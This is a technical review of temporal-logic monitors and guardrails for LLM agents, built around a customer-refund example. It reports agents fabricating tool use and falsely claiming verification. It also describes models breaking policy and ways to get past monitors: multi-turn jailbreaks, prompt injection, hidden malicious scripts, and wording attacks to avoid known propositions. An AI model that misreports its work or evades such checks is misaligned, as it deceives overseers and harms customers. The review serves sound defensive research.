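Even 98% or 99% accuracy is hard to interpret, because the table combines missed and invented propositions. If a proposition is true at 2% of steps, a labeller that never marks it is 98% accurate. The games are also easier to label than customer service, because their actions are short commands, such as taking a knife or opening a door, and the propositions nearly repeat them.

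For free text, the closest comparison is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A labeller does much the same when it decides whether a message implies that the customer knows about a payment. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models on 1,000 such items and counted answers as correct if they matched the majority of 100 human annotators. The models were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. These figures probably overstate the error rate for an ordinary notice of payment, since a third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most. Judging a proposition such as "greeted warmly" may be closer in difficulty to the test items.

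### Labelling each step more than once

If three labellers each wrongly mark p as true at 1% of steps, and their errors are independent, a majority vote makes this error at only 0.03% of steps. This takes three times as much labelling, but it lowers the chance of a false alarm in 100 steps from 63% to 3%. If all three share half of their errors, however, the vote is still wrong at 0.5% of steps or more, and the chance of a false alarm is at least 39%.

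Kohli's measurements suggest that language models share many errors. He estimates the number of independent votes in a panel as

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. His nine models came from seven families and had φ = 0.391, which gives 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, against 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% or so for independent voters. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items.

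The result also holds outside language inference. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten models judging which of two answers is better were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges. Two models that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models is therefore better than running one model repeatedly, but a second source of evidence, such as the email server's record of sent notices, should help more than either.

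### Labels that allow for doubt

A labeller can also output a probability. The probabilities are calibrated if, for example, *verified* is true in 90% of the cases where the labeller assigns it 0.9. With calibrated labels, the company can choose a threshold for each proposition. A higher threshold for *verified* lets fewer unverified refunds through but blocks more legitimate ones.

Calibration requires a sample of conversations labelled by people, and probably a new sample whenever the agent or the labeller changes. A language model's raw scores cannot replace calibration. *PL-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail that passes a model's probabilities for "True" and "False" to a set of logical rules, and acknowledges that these scores are uncalibrated and can misrepresent the facts a policy depends on.

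Even when the probability for each step is calibrated, the probability of a violation also depends on how the judgements at different steps are correlated. Suppose *verified* has probability 0.7 at step 1 and 0.6 at step 3, and the agent certainly pays a refund at step 4. The refund violates R1 if neither verification happened. The probability of this is 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% if the two judgements are independent, but it can be as high as 30% if they rest on the same ambiguous phrase.

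A simpler alternative is to add a third label, "unknown". The monitor then keeps track of every state the automaton could be in. The table shows this for the combined automaton for R1 and R2, on a conversation where the labeller cannot determine whether step 1 was a verification.

| Step | Label | Possible states | What the monitor can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | Waiting | currently satisfied |
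| 1 | verified: unknown | Waiting or Clear | currently satisfied |
| 2 | refund | Failed or Owed | violated, perhaps permanently |
| 3 | notified | Failed or Clear | permanently violated or currently satisfied |

The verdict now depends only on step 1, so a reviewer has to read only that step. If the agent had paid no refund, nobody would have had to read it. But a labeller that often returns "unknown" leaves most refunds without a verdict until someone reviews them.

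In *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022) instead keep the unknown value in a formula and solve the formula again as observations arrive. They also let the user state assumptions about the system. If the payment tool accepts only requests from verified customers, a successful refund at step 2 shows that step 1 was a verification, so the monitor can rule out Failed. The method adds solver time, and a false assumption would make the monitor miss a real violation.

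Uncertainty can also come from the channel between the agent and the monitor. Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, model four kinds of noise: the channel may lose a step, repeat one, swap two neighbours or replace one step's propositions with others, as a labelling error does. They ask which rules are immune to each kind and when a monitor's report is still trustworthy. R1 and R2 are immune to repetition because they contain no X, but swapping a verification with the refund that follows it can produce a violation of R1. For G(not p), lost steps can hide a violation but cannot create one, so an alarm is still trustworthy when steps may have been lost, but the absence of an alarm does not show that the rule was followed.

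### Rules about events that the software records

The most reliable remedy is to write rules only about events that code can read. Fu, Wang and colleagues do this in RAS-Eval, a system for testing agents (*Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, 2025). Its propositions refer to the name and arguments of a tool call, the content of the tool's reply, or the state of the environment, such as whether a particular file exists. Code determines which propositions are true, and a model checker then evaluates the LTL formula on the recorded run.

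RAS-Eval treats a call and its reply as separate events. Software that blocks the refund agent's premature refunds must treat *refund* as true when the agent makes the call, because the money has gone by the time the reply arrives. For R2, *refund* should become true only when a reply confirms the payment, because a failed payment requires no notice.

Even a complete record of calls can omit what a tool did. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent runs a script named audit.py, which secretly creates a forbidden directory. A later step deletes the directory, so neither the log nor the final state shows it. RAS-Eval detects the violation because it checks for the directory after each tool call. Recording the whole environment that often would be impractical, so RAS-Eval observes only what the propositions mention and misses any harm for which nobody wrote a proposition.

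Existing logs often lack the events needed to check a rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) replayed recorded runs from three agent-safety benchmarks through a temporal-logic monitor. The recordings rarely included approvals and never timestamps, so for a rule such as "no transfer without earlier approval", the monitor could do little more than flag every transfer. A company that controls its own software can avoid this by giving the customer a confirmation button or routing every identity check through a tool. A proposition such as "greeted warmly" still has to be judged from the text.

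### When the agent's own report is the evidence

Suppose the agent writes "I've verified your identity" but the log contains no identity check. A labeller that reads only the text will probably mark *verified* as true, and R1 then no longer protects the customer. Interpreting the sentence better would not help, because its meaning is clear but it may be false.

Agents do sometimes report tool use that never happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined runs of 13 models that ended in a wrong answer. The share of these runs with fabricated tool use ranged from 0% to 42.5%, depending on the model. In 462 of the commercial models' 469 runs without a tool call, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer in one message, and the surrounding software accepted the answer and stopped before the tool ran. The text therefore contained a request and a supposed result,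 although no tool had run. The rates depend on this software as well as on the models. One model issued tool calls in 61% of its runs with this software and in 93.5% with a different interface.

False reports are also common when a tool runs but returns nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents asserted a value at most 1.2% of the time under any prompt when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but withheld the value for lack of permission, they did so 45.3% of the time under a typical deployment prompt. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which agents accept faulty data when they first receive it and build an answer on it. A hook for *verified* should therefore check that the identity service returned a match for this customer, not just a status of "ok".

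It is less clear how often this happens in deployment. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes found. This figure doesn't show how many sessions contained an inaccurate self-report. The paper also cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". So if one agent checks identities and another pays refunds, the paying agent's report that an identity was checked may only repeat the other agent's claim.

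The company can give the claim its own proposition, *claimed*, which is true when the agent tells someone that it has verified the customer. *Verified* then comes only from the identity service's record, and a further rule compares the two:

G(claimed → once verified)

The false report now counts as a violation instead of evidence of compliance. A language model still has to recognise *claimed* in the text, but its mistakes no longer affect R1. If there is no independent record, for example when a clerk checks a passport at a counter and tells the agent, *verified* should stay "unknown" until the clerk enters the check in the system.

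## How accurately temporal-logic monitors judge language-model agents

Instead of using propositions and a monitor, a company could give a language model the log and the rules in plain English and ask which steps broke a rule. Such an LLM judge needs no formula, but it has to recognise the events and track their order by itself. Alamdari and colleagues compared LLM judges with TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance), which uses a language model only to label events and tracks their order by progression.

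### One step of TRAC

TRAC repeats five operations at every step:

1. It passes the new input to the agent's model and records the answer.
2. The labeller reads the history so far and returns the propositions that are true at this step.
3. Progression rewrites the formula into what the rest of the run must satisfy.
4. If the formula has changed, TRAC adds the step number, the input, the answer, the propositions and the new formula to the witness.
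5. TRAC reports "violated" if the formula has become "false", "satisfied" if it has become "true", and "not violated or satisfied yet" otherwise, along with the witness.

An audit works in the same way, except that the inputs and answers come from the log.

TRAC uses the three verdicts of LTL3, so it can never report a violation of R2 or of Alamdari and colleagues' own example, the rule that a company must eventually pay every valid invoice.

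### Restarting after a verdict

Basic TRAC reports only the first violation of a rule. The variant with a reset restores the original formula and empties the witness after a final verdict, so for a rule such as "do not drop things", it reports a violation each time the agent drops something.

The published algorithm restarts after "satisfied" as well as "violated", so it would report the proper refund in trace A as a violation of R1. The company can prevent this with a proposition that stays true once the agent has verified the customer. The restarted formula then becomes "true" at step 2 instead of "false".

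Resetting the monitor can also hide violations, as it did for the investor who bought bonds. If an agent is allowed to load a package only once but loads it three times, the monitor reports the second load, resets, and treats the third as the first.

### The auditing experiment

Alamdari and colleagues had several language models carry out tasks in the IPC-Trucks, TextWorld and ScienceWorld simulations. They told the models to follow certain rules, which the models sometimes broke. The delivery task in IPC-Trucks had 20 packages and 27 rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1. The cooking game in TextWorld had four rules, one of which required the agent to examine each item in the step after taking it. ScienceWorld had five rules, including measuring a substance's temperature before putting it into a box.

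They then audited the logs in four ways:

- A zero-shot judge received the log and the rules in English.
- A few-shot judge also received one to three examples for each rule, in which an agent kept or broke it.
- A few-shot judge with labels was also told which propositions were true at each step, according to code that read the state of the simulation.
- TRAC with resets used a language model as its labeller.

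The measure was the F1 score, averaged over 40 runs. It combines precision, the share of reported violations that are real, with recall, the share of real violations that the method reports:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a log contains ten violations and an auditor reports twelve, of which eight are real, precision is 8/12, recall is 8/10 and F1 is about 0.73. Alamdari and colleagues also count correctly identified satisfactions in their definition, so their scores measure more than how well a method catches violations.

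A chart shows the scores without listing the values. TRAC consistently scored highest, and even with a small model as its labeller, it beat the largest models judging alone. This was true even in IPC-Trucks, where many labels were wrong.

Giving the judges the correct labels, which should have kept them from misreading individual events, did not reliably raise their scores. Alamdari and colleagues therefore attribute much of the failure to errors in reasoning about how events relate over time.

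They also argue that TRAC makes auditing affordable for companies that cannot pay for frontier models. This is plausible, but they don't report either method's cost per log, and TRAC needs its labeller at every step, whereas a judge reads the log once.

### How fair the comparison was

The experiment took its correct answers from TRAC itself, run with resets and perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through wrong labels, not because a formula misstated its rule or a reset produced a strange verdict. The judges worked from the English rules, so any difference between the English and the formula counted against them.

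Such differences are possible for several rules. Under their prompt, the judges had to treat an action as done even if it broke a rule. A judge that did so would report both the second and the third loading of the same package, but a monitor with resets might report only the second. The temperature rule in ScienceWorld is a precedence rule like R1. If its formula used a proposition that was true only at the moment of measurement, the reset would have turned compliant runs into violations. The paper gives the rules only in English, so a reader would have to check the published code to see whether either problem occurred.

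Most of the rules are simple enough that any sensible reading gives the same answer, so this problem is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but it makes the size of the gap uncertain. Kekatos and colleagues were more careful when they replayed recorded agent runs, checking one result with two other monitors, DejaVu and VeriMon. A second monitor can expose a bug in the first, but it will repeat the mistake if the formula is wrong. To rule that out, people would have to judge a sample of the logs against the English rules.

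The prompts also put the judges at a disadvantage. A complete plan in IPC-Trucks has more than 50 actions, so a judge had to make more than 1,300 decisions about rules and actions in one answer. The prompt asked for one line per action, without any working shown. TRAC's labeller considered only one action at a time. Some of TRAC's advantage may come from splitting the task into small questions. A company could also do this with a judge by asking about one rule at a time.

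The judges with labels were also told not to use the labels for earlier steps. They could use only the current action, past actions and the labels for the current step. To apply a rule about order, a judge therefore had to infer the earlier labels from the text of past actions. The finding that labels did not help is weaker evidence about temporal reasoning than it would be if the judges could have used all the labels.

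Finally, the experiment tests only rules that a finite log can definitely violate. It includes no response rules without deadlines, such as R2 or the rule about invoices, so it doesn't show how well either method would detect a notice that never came.

### Tests on synthetic traces

Alamdari and colleagues also tested temporal reasoning separately from labelling. They generated random traces in which each step names an animal, a shape, a colour and a number, for example a red oval with the number 19 beside a deer. These facts are hard to misread. Because they are random, a model can't guess one event from another, whereas in a real log it might guess that a payment followed an invoice.

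The models judged whether a complete trace satisfied a simple or a complex rule. The simple rule was F(A and X F B), which requires A at some step and B at a later one. A program can check it by remembering only whether A has occurred. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives. A small version would require a toucan, then later a crane or a pelican, then later a deer. The full version had four levels of such choices and 16 ways to satisfy it. Half of the traces were valid, so guessing would be right about half the time.

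| What varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the events, from 1 to 1,000 steps | smaller models got worse from a gap of about 10 and fell almost to chance; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models got worse as the gap grew; smaller models fell to chance |
| Number of rules to judge, from 1 to 20 | smaller models got markedly worse | frontier models got worse as well |
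| Number of things described at each step | smaller models got worse; frontier models stayed accurate | frontier models got worse as well |

The table suggests that a strong model can judge whether a fairly long log follows one simple rule. The case for a monitor is stronger when there are many rules or a rule has many branches.

The table makes the causes of the decline look clearer than they are. When the gap between events grew, the whole trace grew with it, so accuracy may have fallen because of the length of the text rather than the distance between the events. The test with several complex rules has a similar problem. The typical gap was about 23 steps for one rule, 117 for five, 91 for ten and 40 for twenty, so a drop in accuracy between one rule and five could be partly due to the longer gap.

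Alamdari and colleagues also tested whether unclear wording caused the judges' errors. They stated each of seven patterns, including absence and response, in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the LTL formula. None of the three reliably improved accuracy across models and patterns. The informal wording was sometimes ambiguous. One rule said that after a square a fox should not appear until a circle does, which leaves open whether a circle must appear at all. The formula used U, so a trace with a square and no circle was invalid. The precise wording made this explicit. Since it did not reliably help, ambiguity was probably not the judges' main problem.

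These tests did not include TRAC. Alamdari and colleagues explain that it makes no mistakes when the labels are correct. This claim needs qualifying because the models had to call every trace valid or invalid, while TRAC has a third verdict. If B never follows A, TRAC reports "not violated or satisfied yet" at the end of the trace. An auditor can safely read that verdict as "invalid" for this rule, but for the response pattern it does not settle whether the trace is valid.

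### Newer models and judges that write code

These experiments used GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B. Stronger models have appeared since, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which Zhan and colleagues tested on translating rules into LTL. Newer judges may stay accurate over longer gaps and with more rules, but newer labellers should also make fewer mistakes, so better models do not necessarily favour the judge. The finding that small labellers beat large judges is the most likely to change, because it compares a weak model inside TRAC with the best judge available at the time.

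A language-model judge with a programming tool would be a stronger alternative to a temporal-logic monitor. Actions in IPC-Trucks are short commands, such as loading package 1 into area a1. A model could write a script to find the commands and check their order, and the script would work as reliably after 500 steps as at the start. Alamdari and colleagues did not give their judges such a tool, and they list monitors written by language models as future work.

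In *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, Cohen and Peled (2024) showed how a language model could write a monitor. They prompt the model to translate a rule from English into past-time LTL and then build a monitor for the formula in stages. Some of the prompts ask the model to check its own output, and they report that this helped significantly.

A language-model judge that writes code to check the order of events works much like a temporal-logic monitor, since ordinary software makes the decision. They still differ in who wrote the rule and whether anyone checked it. If the script treats "before" as "immediately before", it will make the same mistake on every log, but a reviewer can find that mistake by reading the script once. A judge that doesn't write code may misread the rule in one conversation and not in the next. For free text, the script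 would still need a labeller to recognise events such as a notice or a greeting.

### RAS-Eval's checks on tool calls

RAS-Eval avoids most labelling errors because its propositions concern tool calls, their results and the state of the computer. Fu and colleagues turn each recorded run into a single-path model with a starting state, one state for each event, and a final state that repeats forever. The model checker nuXmv then evaluates the formula. No tool event occurs in the final state, so if the agent paid a refund and never sent the notice, R2 is false, whereas TRAC would not give a definite answer.

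Fu and colleagues also made their own comparison of the kinds of rule that seven evaluation and rule-checking systems support directly. Only RAS-Eval and Claw-Eval supported rules about several events, which R1 requires. Only RAS-Eval supported rules about several successive states of the computer. The comparison covers what the released rules can express, not how accurate they are.

Fu and colleagues' benchmark has 200 ordinary tasks and 800 attacks across 66 scenarios with 526 tools. The attacks hide instructions in text that the agent reads, misdescribe a tool, or place malicious code in a tool or a skill (an add-on for the agent). They ran various models in eight agent harnesses (the software that carries out a model's tool calls) and found that agents still behaved insecurely with strong defences in place.

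That finding is about the agents, which were measured with RAS-Eval. Fu and colleagues emphasise that its verdicts are deterministic, so the same recorded run always gets the same verdict, whereas an LLM judge may change its verdict when the log is merely reworded or reformatted. But the verdicts can still be wrong. Language-model agents generated the tasks and their formulas, and a formula that forbids the wrong directory will produce the wrong verdict every time. Fu and colleagues reply that a flawed formula has to be corrected only once, which is an advantage if somebody notices the flaw.

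The tasks run in isolated containers, where a local server stands in for the attacker and receives only fake data. This setup lets evaluators see whether an attack causes harm, not just whether the agent attempts something risky, but it doesn't cover real customers or an attacker who changes tactics after a failure.

### Monitors for conversations

Many harmful conversations involve no tool calls at all. In a multi-turn jailbreak, a user gets a model to give forbidden help through a series of messages that each look innocent. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, check conversations for such attacks with 15 propositions and ten forbidden patterns written in LTLf. Some propositions describe the user's message, such as a request to carry something out, and others describe the model's reply, such as whether it gives procedural detail or an effective refusal. Four patterns concern a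 single turn, and six concern two adjacent turns. A pattern of the second kind could read:

F(harmful_goal and X(request and procedural_detail))

The software compiles each pattern into an automaton. During a conversation, it runs each reply through the automata and releases the reply only if no pattern matches. A harmful request alone never triggers an alarm, because every pattern also requires substantial help from the model.

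Li and colleagues warn against propositions that already contain the verdict. If a proposition meant "the model gave harmful help", the formula would only repeat the labeller's opinion. Propositions that recorded only particular words, however, would miss paraphrases. For the refund agent, a proposition such as *properly verified refund* would already contain the verdict and leave nothing for R1 to check.

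SpecGuard still leaves some of the temporal reasoning to the labeller. An attacker could put a harmless question between the two turns in the pattern above, so that they were no longer adjacent. Some of SpecGuard's propositions address this by summarising the earlier conversation, such as whether a goal from several turns ago is still active. The formulas can then stay short, but the labeller has to track the goal and detect when the user has dropped it. In TRAC, the formula itself can carry an obligation over any number of steps.

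Li and colleagues report that SpecGuard consistently outperformed representative open-source guard models on benchmarks of multi-turn attacks while limiting false alarms. Guard models are classifiers that mostly judge individual messages or exchanges, so they are easier to beat than a frontier model that reads the whole conversation. Li and colleagues also showed that the witnesses reproduce the alarms. This makes alarms easy to inspect, but a false alarm caused by a wrong label is just as reproducible. Benchmarks of existing attacks also don't test what would happen if attackers learned the 15 propositions and worded their messages to avoid them.

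Li and colleagues write that nobody had previously applied runtime verification to a model's conversations. But Kekatos and colleagues, in their survey of formal methods for fact-checking, cite earlier work from 2026 by Cohen and colleagues, *Temporal Guardrails for LLM Conversations*. Its system, TemporalGuard, checks conversations against past-time rules. The rule that the refund agent must not announce a refund before paying it would take this form:

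G(notified → once refund)

A monitor can check this as soon as the agent writes the announcement, so software could hold the announcement back. The survey describes TemporalGuard's design but not its accuracy, so it can't be used to rank TemporalGuard against SpecGuard or TRAC.

*RvLLM* (2025) describes a monitor for a different kind of mistake, in which a model's output conflicts with expert knowledge. Experts write constraints in a purpose-built language called ESL, and the software applies them by forward chaining, which derives whatever follows from known facts. The developers report good results on three tasks, using specifications they wrote for each one. They acknowledge that ESL cannot express more complex constraints on behaviour and that the system can reason only by forward chaining. The results therefore provide little evidence about rules on the order of events, or about tasks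 without a specification written in advance.

### Rare violations in long deployments

TRAC's scores come from simulated tasks in which agents broke the rules often enough to give the auditors violations to find. Violations may be much rarer in a real deployment, and an F1 score does not carry over between settings with different violation rates. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of the conversations containing a violation and raises a false alarm in 1% of the rest will have a lower F1 score where violations are rarer, because a larger share of its alarms will be false.

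| Conversations with a violation, of 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 28,500 | 700 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% | 0.16 |

The monitor has the same detection rate and false-alarm rate in both rows, but in the second row staff would have to read about eleven flagged conversations to find one real violation. A company should therefore ask for both rates separately and work out the precision for its own agent.

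Measuring the detection rate on a deployed agent is harder. In the second row, the monitor misses five violations among the almost 99,000 conversations it did not flag. If staff read 1,000 of these at random, they have only about a 5% chance of finding even one. The company would learn more by creating violations in a test copy of the system, for instance by switching off the identity check in some conversations, and counting how many the monitor reports. It would need to repeat the test when it changes the agent or the labeller.

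## Predicting and preventing violations during a run

If a monitor reports a premature refund only after the payment, the money is already gone. Software can prevent the violation only by acting earlier, either by checking each proposed action before it runs or by forecasting a violation while the agent can still change course.

### What a halting monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider showed that monitors whose only power is to stop the system they observe can enforce only safety properties. Such a monitor has to decide from the steps so far, so it has grounds to stop a run only when the next step would make a violation certain. R1 is a safety property, and the monitor can stop trace B just before the refund at step 1. A run that violates R2 has no step that makes the violation certain, and stopping the agent would prevent it from sending the notice.

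A halting monitor can enforce R3, which requires a notice within two steps of the refund, by stopping the agent when it is about to let the second step pass without a notice. The recorded run then contains no certain violation, but the customer still has no notice, which may not be what the company wanted.

Software that can act as well as halt is more effective. It could send the notice itself as soon as the payment tool reports success. This makes the notice likely but not certain, because the mail service may fail. Some safety rules also cannot be enforced because another party performs the violating act. The company can block the agent's refund, but it may be unable to stop a customer from closing an account.

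### Shielding

Shielding takes the acts of other parties into account. Alshiekh and colleagues applied it to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018). A shield permits an action only if the agent can still keep the rule afterwards, whatever the environment does. It needs an automaton for the rule and a model of the environment that lists the possible responses to each action. From these, software works out which states are safe:

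1. It marks every state in which the rule is already violated as lost.
2. It marks a state as lost if every available action could lead to a lost state through some response of the environment.
3. It repeats the second operation until no further state is lost.

The remaining states are safe, and each has at least one action that is certain to lead to another safe state. The shield permits only those actions.

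Suppose R3 applies, each step is one tool call, and the mail service sometimes fails for one step but never for two in a row. The shield permits a refund because the service will work in at least one of the next two steps. If it works in the first, the shield permits only the notice, since the service might be down in the second. R3 alone would have let the agent wait. If outages could start at any time and last any number of steps, the shield would forbid all refunds because none would be safe.

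The guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the environment. For a customer-service agent, the environment includes a customer who can type anything, so nobody can write a model that is both complete and useful. Most methods for language-model agents therefore check the proposed action without such a model, or estimate the risk of a violation from samples or earlier runs.

### Sampling possible continuations

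Alamdari and colleagues extend TRAC with a forecast. At each step, the agent's model generates m possible continuations of k steps, and the monitor checks each of them. The estimated risk is:

risk ≈ (number of continuations with a violation) / m

When the risk reaches a threshold, the software intervenes in one of three ways:

- Resampling: the model generates five candidate outputs, and the software uses the one with the fewest predicted violations.
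- Prompting: the software puts the formula left over from progression into English, adds it to the prompt and tells the model to check its compliance. For the refund agent, this could be a reminder that it still owes a notice.
- Switching: a second copy of the model, which has instructions to keep the rules but none to do the task, chooses the output.

They tested each intervention in the delivery, cooking and science simulations, forecasting three steps ahead, with 40 runs per method. In every combination of model and simulation, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, and task reward did not fall significantly. Both results appear only in charts, so the size of the effect is hard to state precisely.

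Finding that at least one intervention works is also a weaker result than it may seem, because a company has to choose an intervention before it knows which one works for its agent. Alamdari and colleagues deliberately used models that could do the tasks but still broke rules fairly often. With a stronger model, there would be fewer violations to prevent.

The forecast is limited because the sampled continuations contain no new inputs from the environment. If a continuation includes a call to the identity service, the model must generate the response itself. A three-step forecast may also be too short. One rule from the auditing experiment allows the agent to take a knife only if it uses the knife within the next four steps. A three-step forecast made before the agent takes the knife ends before a violation of this rule could become certain.

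Sampling also takes a lot of computation. Five continuations of three steps each would mean generating and labelling 15 extra outputs at every step of the real run. If the true risk of a violation were 10%, there would be a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five continuations contained one. None of this is necessary for R1, because software can check the refund call itself before the tool runs.

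### Checking tool calls with a solver

Agent-C makes such a check on every tool call. As *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* explains, it translates the rules into first-order logic, where R1 takes this form:

∀t (tool(t) = refund → ∃t′ (t′ < t and tool(t′) = verify))

The software describes the calls so far and the proposed call in the same logic, then uses the solver Z3 to check whether any continuation could still satisfy all the rules. It permits the call only if Z3 finds that one could, so it also blocks the call if Z3 runs out of time.

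Rules can also refer to the company's records. In one test, a customer who had paid by credit card demanded a refund to a PayPal account. The policy in the prompt forbade this, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund. Agent-C compared the requested payment method with the one on record and rejected the call, and Claude passed the case to a human.

With an open-weight model, Agent-C works while the model is generating the call, so it can discard just the faulty part and continue from there. Commercial providers do not expose the token probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to resend the whole prompt after a rejection. On airline tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, resending raised the average input from 3,885 to 6,522 tokens and lowered the share of tasks completed within policy from 39.3% to 36.7%.

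#### What 100% conformance means

The developers tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. They measured conformance, the percentage of runs that followed the policy, and utility, the percentage that followed the policy and completed the task.

| Model and tasks | Conformance without Agent-C | Conformance with Agent-C | Utility without Agent-C | Utility with Agent-C |
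|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 100 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

The pooled utility figures in the paper's abstract are different and do not follow from these results.

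The developers had already proved that any call Agent-C permits leaves the run compliant with the encoded rules, so a score below 100% would have pointed to a bug or to a difference between the encoded rules and those used for scoring. The 100% score therefore supports the software's correctness, but it does not show that the formulas capture the written policy.

The developers also wrote 17 adversarial tasks for each domain, in which a customer tries to get something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm in 29% of the retail tasks without Agent-C, while no agent did harm with it. But a run counted as harmful only if it also violated the policy, so an agent that always follows the policy has a harm rate of zero by definition.

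One of the encoded events is weaker evidence than it appears. When the policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation, the agent records it by calling a tool named *action_confirmed*. If a rule checks only for this call, the agent can satisfy it without asking the customer. The evidence comes from the agent being monitored, as it does when an agent claims to have verified someone.

The guarantee is also weaker for response rules. If the agent tries to end a conversation while R2 requires a notice, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. The theorem about complete runs covers only those that end normally, so it does not ensure that the customer gets the notice.

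The utility gains also need careful interpretation because an unrestricted agent gets no credit for a task it completed in breach of policy. Part of the gain may therefore come from turning those runs into compliant ones. The figures do not show how many legitimate requests Agent-C blocked.

#### Generated specifications

The developers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the Agent-C rules from the English policy. With Qwen3-8B on the ordinary retail tasks, these rules gave 100% conformance and 42.1% utility, the same as the handwritten ones. The generated rules differed mainly by including redundant checks.

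The utility figure is more informative than the conformance figure because it suggests that the generated rules did not block more of the tasks this model could complete. Conformance could be perfect even with a mistaken rule if the scoring used the same rule. The comparison covers one policy and one small agent, with no adversarial customers, who would be most likely to find a missing condition.

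### Contracts for tool calls

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks tool calls against LTLf formulas by progression. Each rule is a contract made up of an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption describes what the environment must provide, such as valid information from the policy service, and the guarantee describes what the agent must then do. If the policy service fails, ContrAgent attributes the failure to the environment instead of the agent.

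When a proposed call would permanently violate a guarantee, ContrAgent rejects it and removes it from the monitored trace, so a blocked refund does not leave R1 violated for the rest of the conversation. The agent receives a message that names the rule and may suggest what to do first, such as checking the policy. A contract can instead redirect the call to a safer one or pass the decision to a human.

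ContrAgent handles duties differently depending on their deadline. If a rule requires a notice as the next action, the software prompts the agent for it and rejects any other action. Under R2, it can only keep the duty open and remind the agent at the end of the session. If the agent ignores the reminder, the contract fails.

The main test used SOPBench, which gives agents operating procedures in seven customer-service domains. The procedure permits the requested action in some tasks and forbids it in others. The test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on 40 tasks per domain.

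| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked | Median time added per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. The weaker agent completed fewer permitted tasks under every method.

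This is good evidence that software enforces a precise procedure more reliably than a prompt does. It is weaker evidence about company policies in general, because the contracts came from the benchmark's own explicit list of constraints. The 98% also depends on which violations the agents attempt. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded unsafe runs from the same benchmark, the contracts caught about 75%. The researchers attribute most of the misses to conditions that no contract covered. ContrAgent was originally derived from software by Sponsio Labs, where two of its three developers work, so an independent test would be valuable.

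They also replayed recorded prompt-injection attacks from AgentDojo. For GPT-4o, contracts written without knowledge of the attacks reduced the attack success rate from 47.7% to 11.1%, and the agent would have completed one fewer ordinary task. The replay stops counting at the first blocked call, so it cannot show whether a live agent would have carried out the attack another way. Across all the models, 82% of the attacks that got through involved no malicious tool call, and some harmed the user through the text of the reply.

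### Learning rules and risks from earlier runs

Agent-C and ContrAgent need someone to supply the policy. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, have a language model propose additional rules after reading completed runs. This critic writes formulas such as:

G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X(not craft_wooden_pickaxe))

One rule forbids an agent in Minecraft from making a second wooden pickaxe. During later runs, a verifier checks each proposed action against an automaton for the rules. If the action breaks a rule, the agent learns which one and has to choose again.

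The critic takes its rules from error messages, wasted actions, and situations in which the existing rules permitted no action. Gokhale and colleagues give a theorem that a run of N steps can produce at most N rules if every state must keep a permitted action. Their proof counts only one condition per observed state, but a state in which two propositions are true can support a separate rule for each, so the bound does not hold as stated.

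LogicGuard raised task completion by 25% over an existing planner on 100 household tasks and improved efficiency and safety in Minecraft. The household result measures competence more than compliance. A drawback of learning safety rules from past runs is that an agent may have to pay a premature refund before the critic proposes R1.

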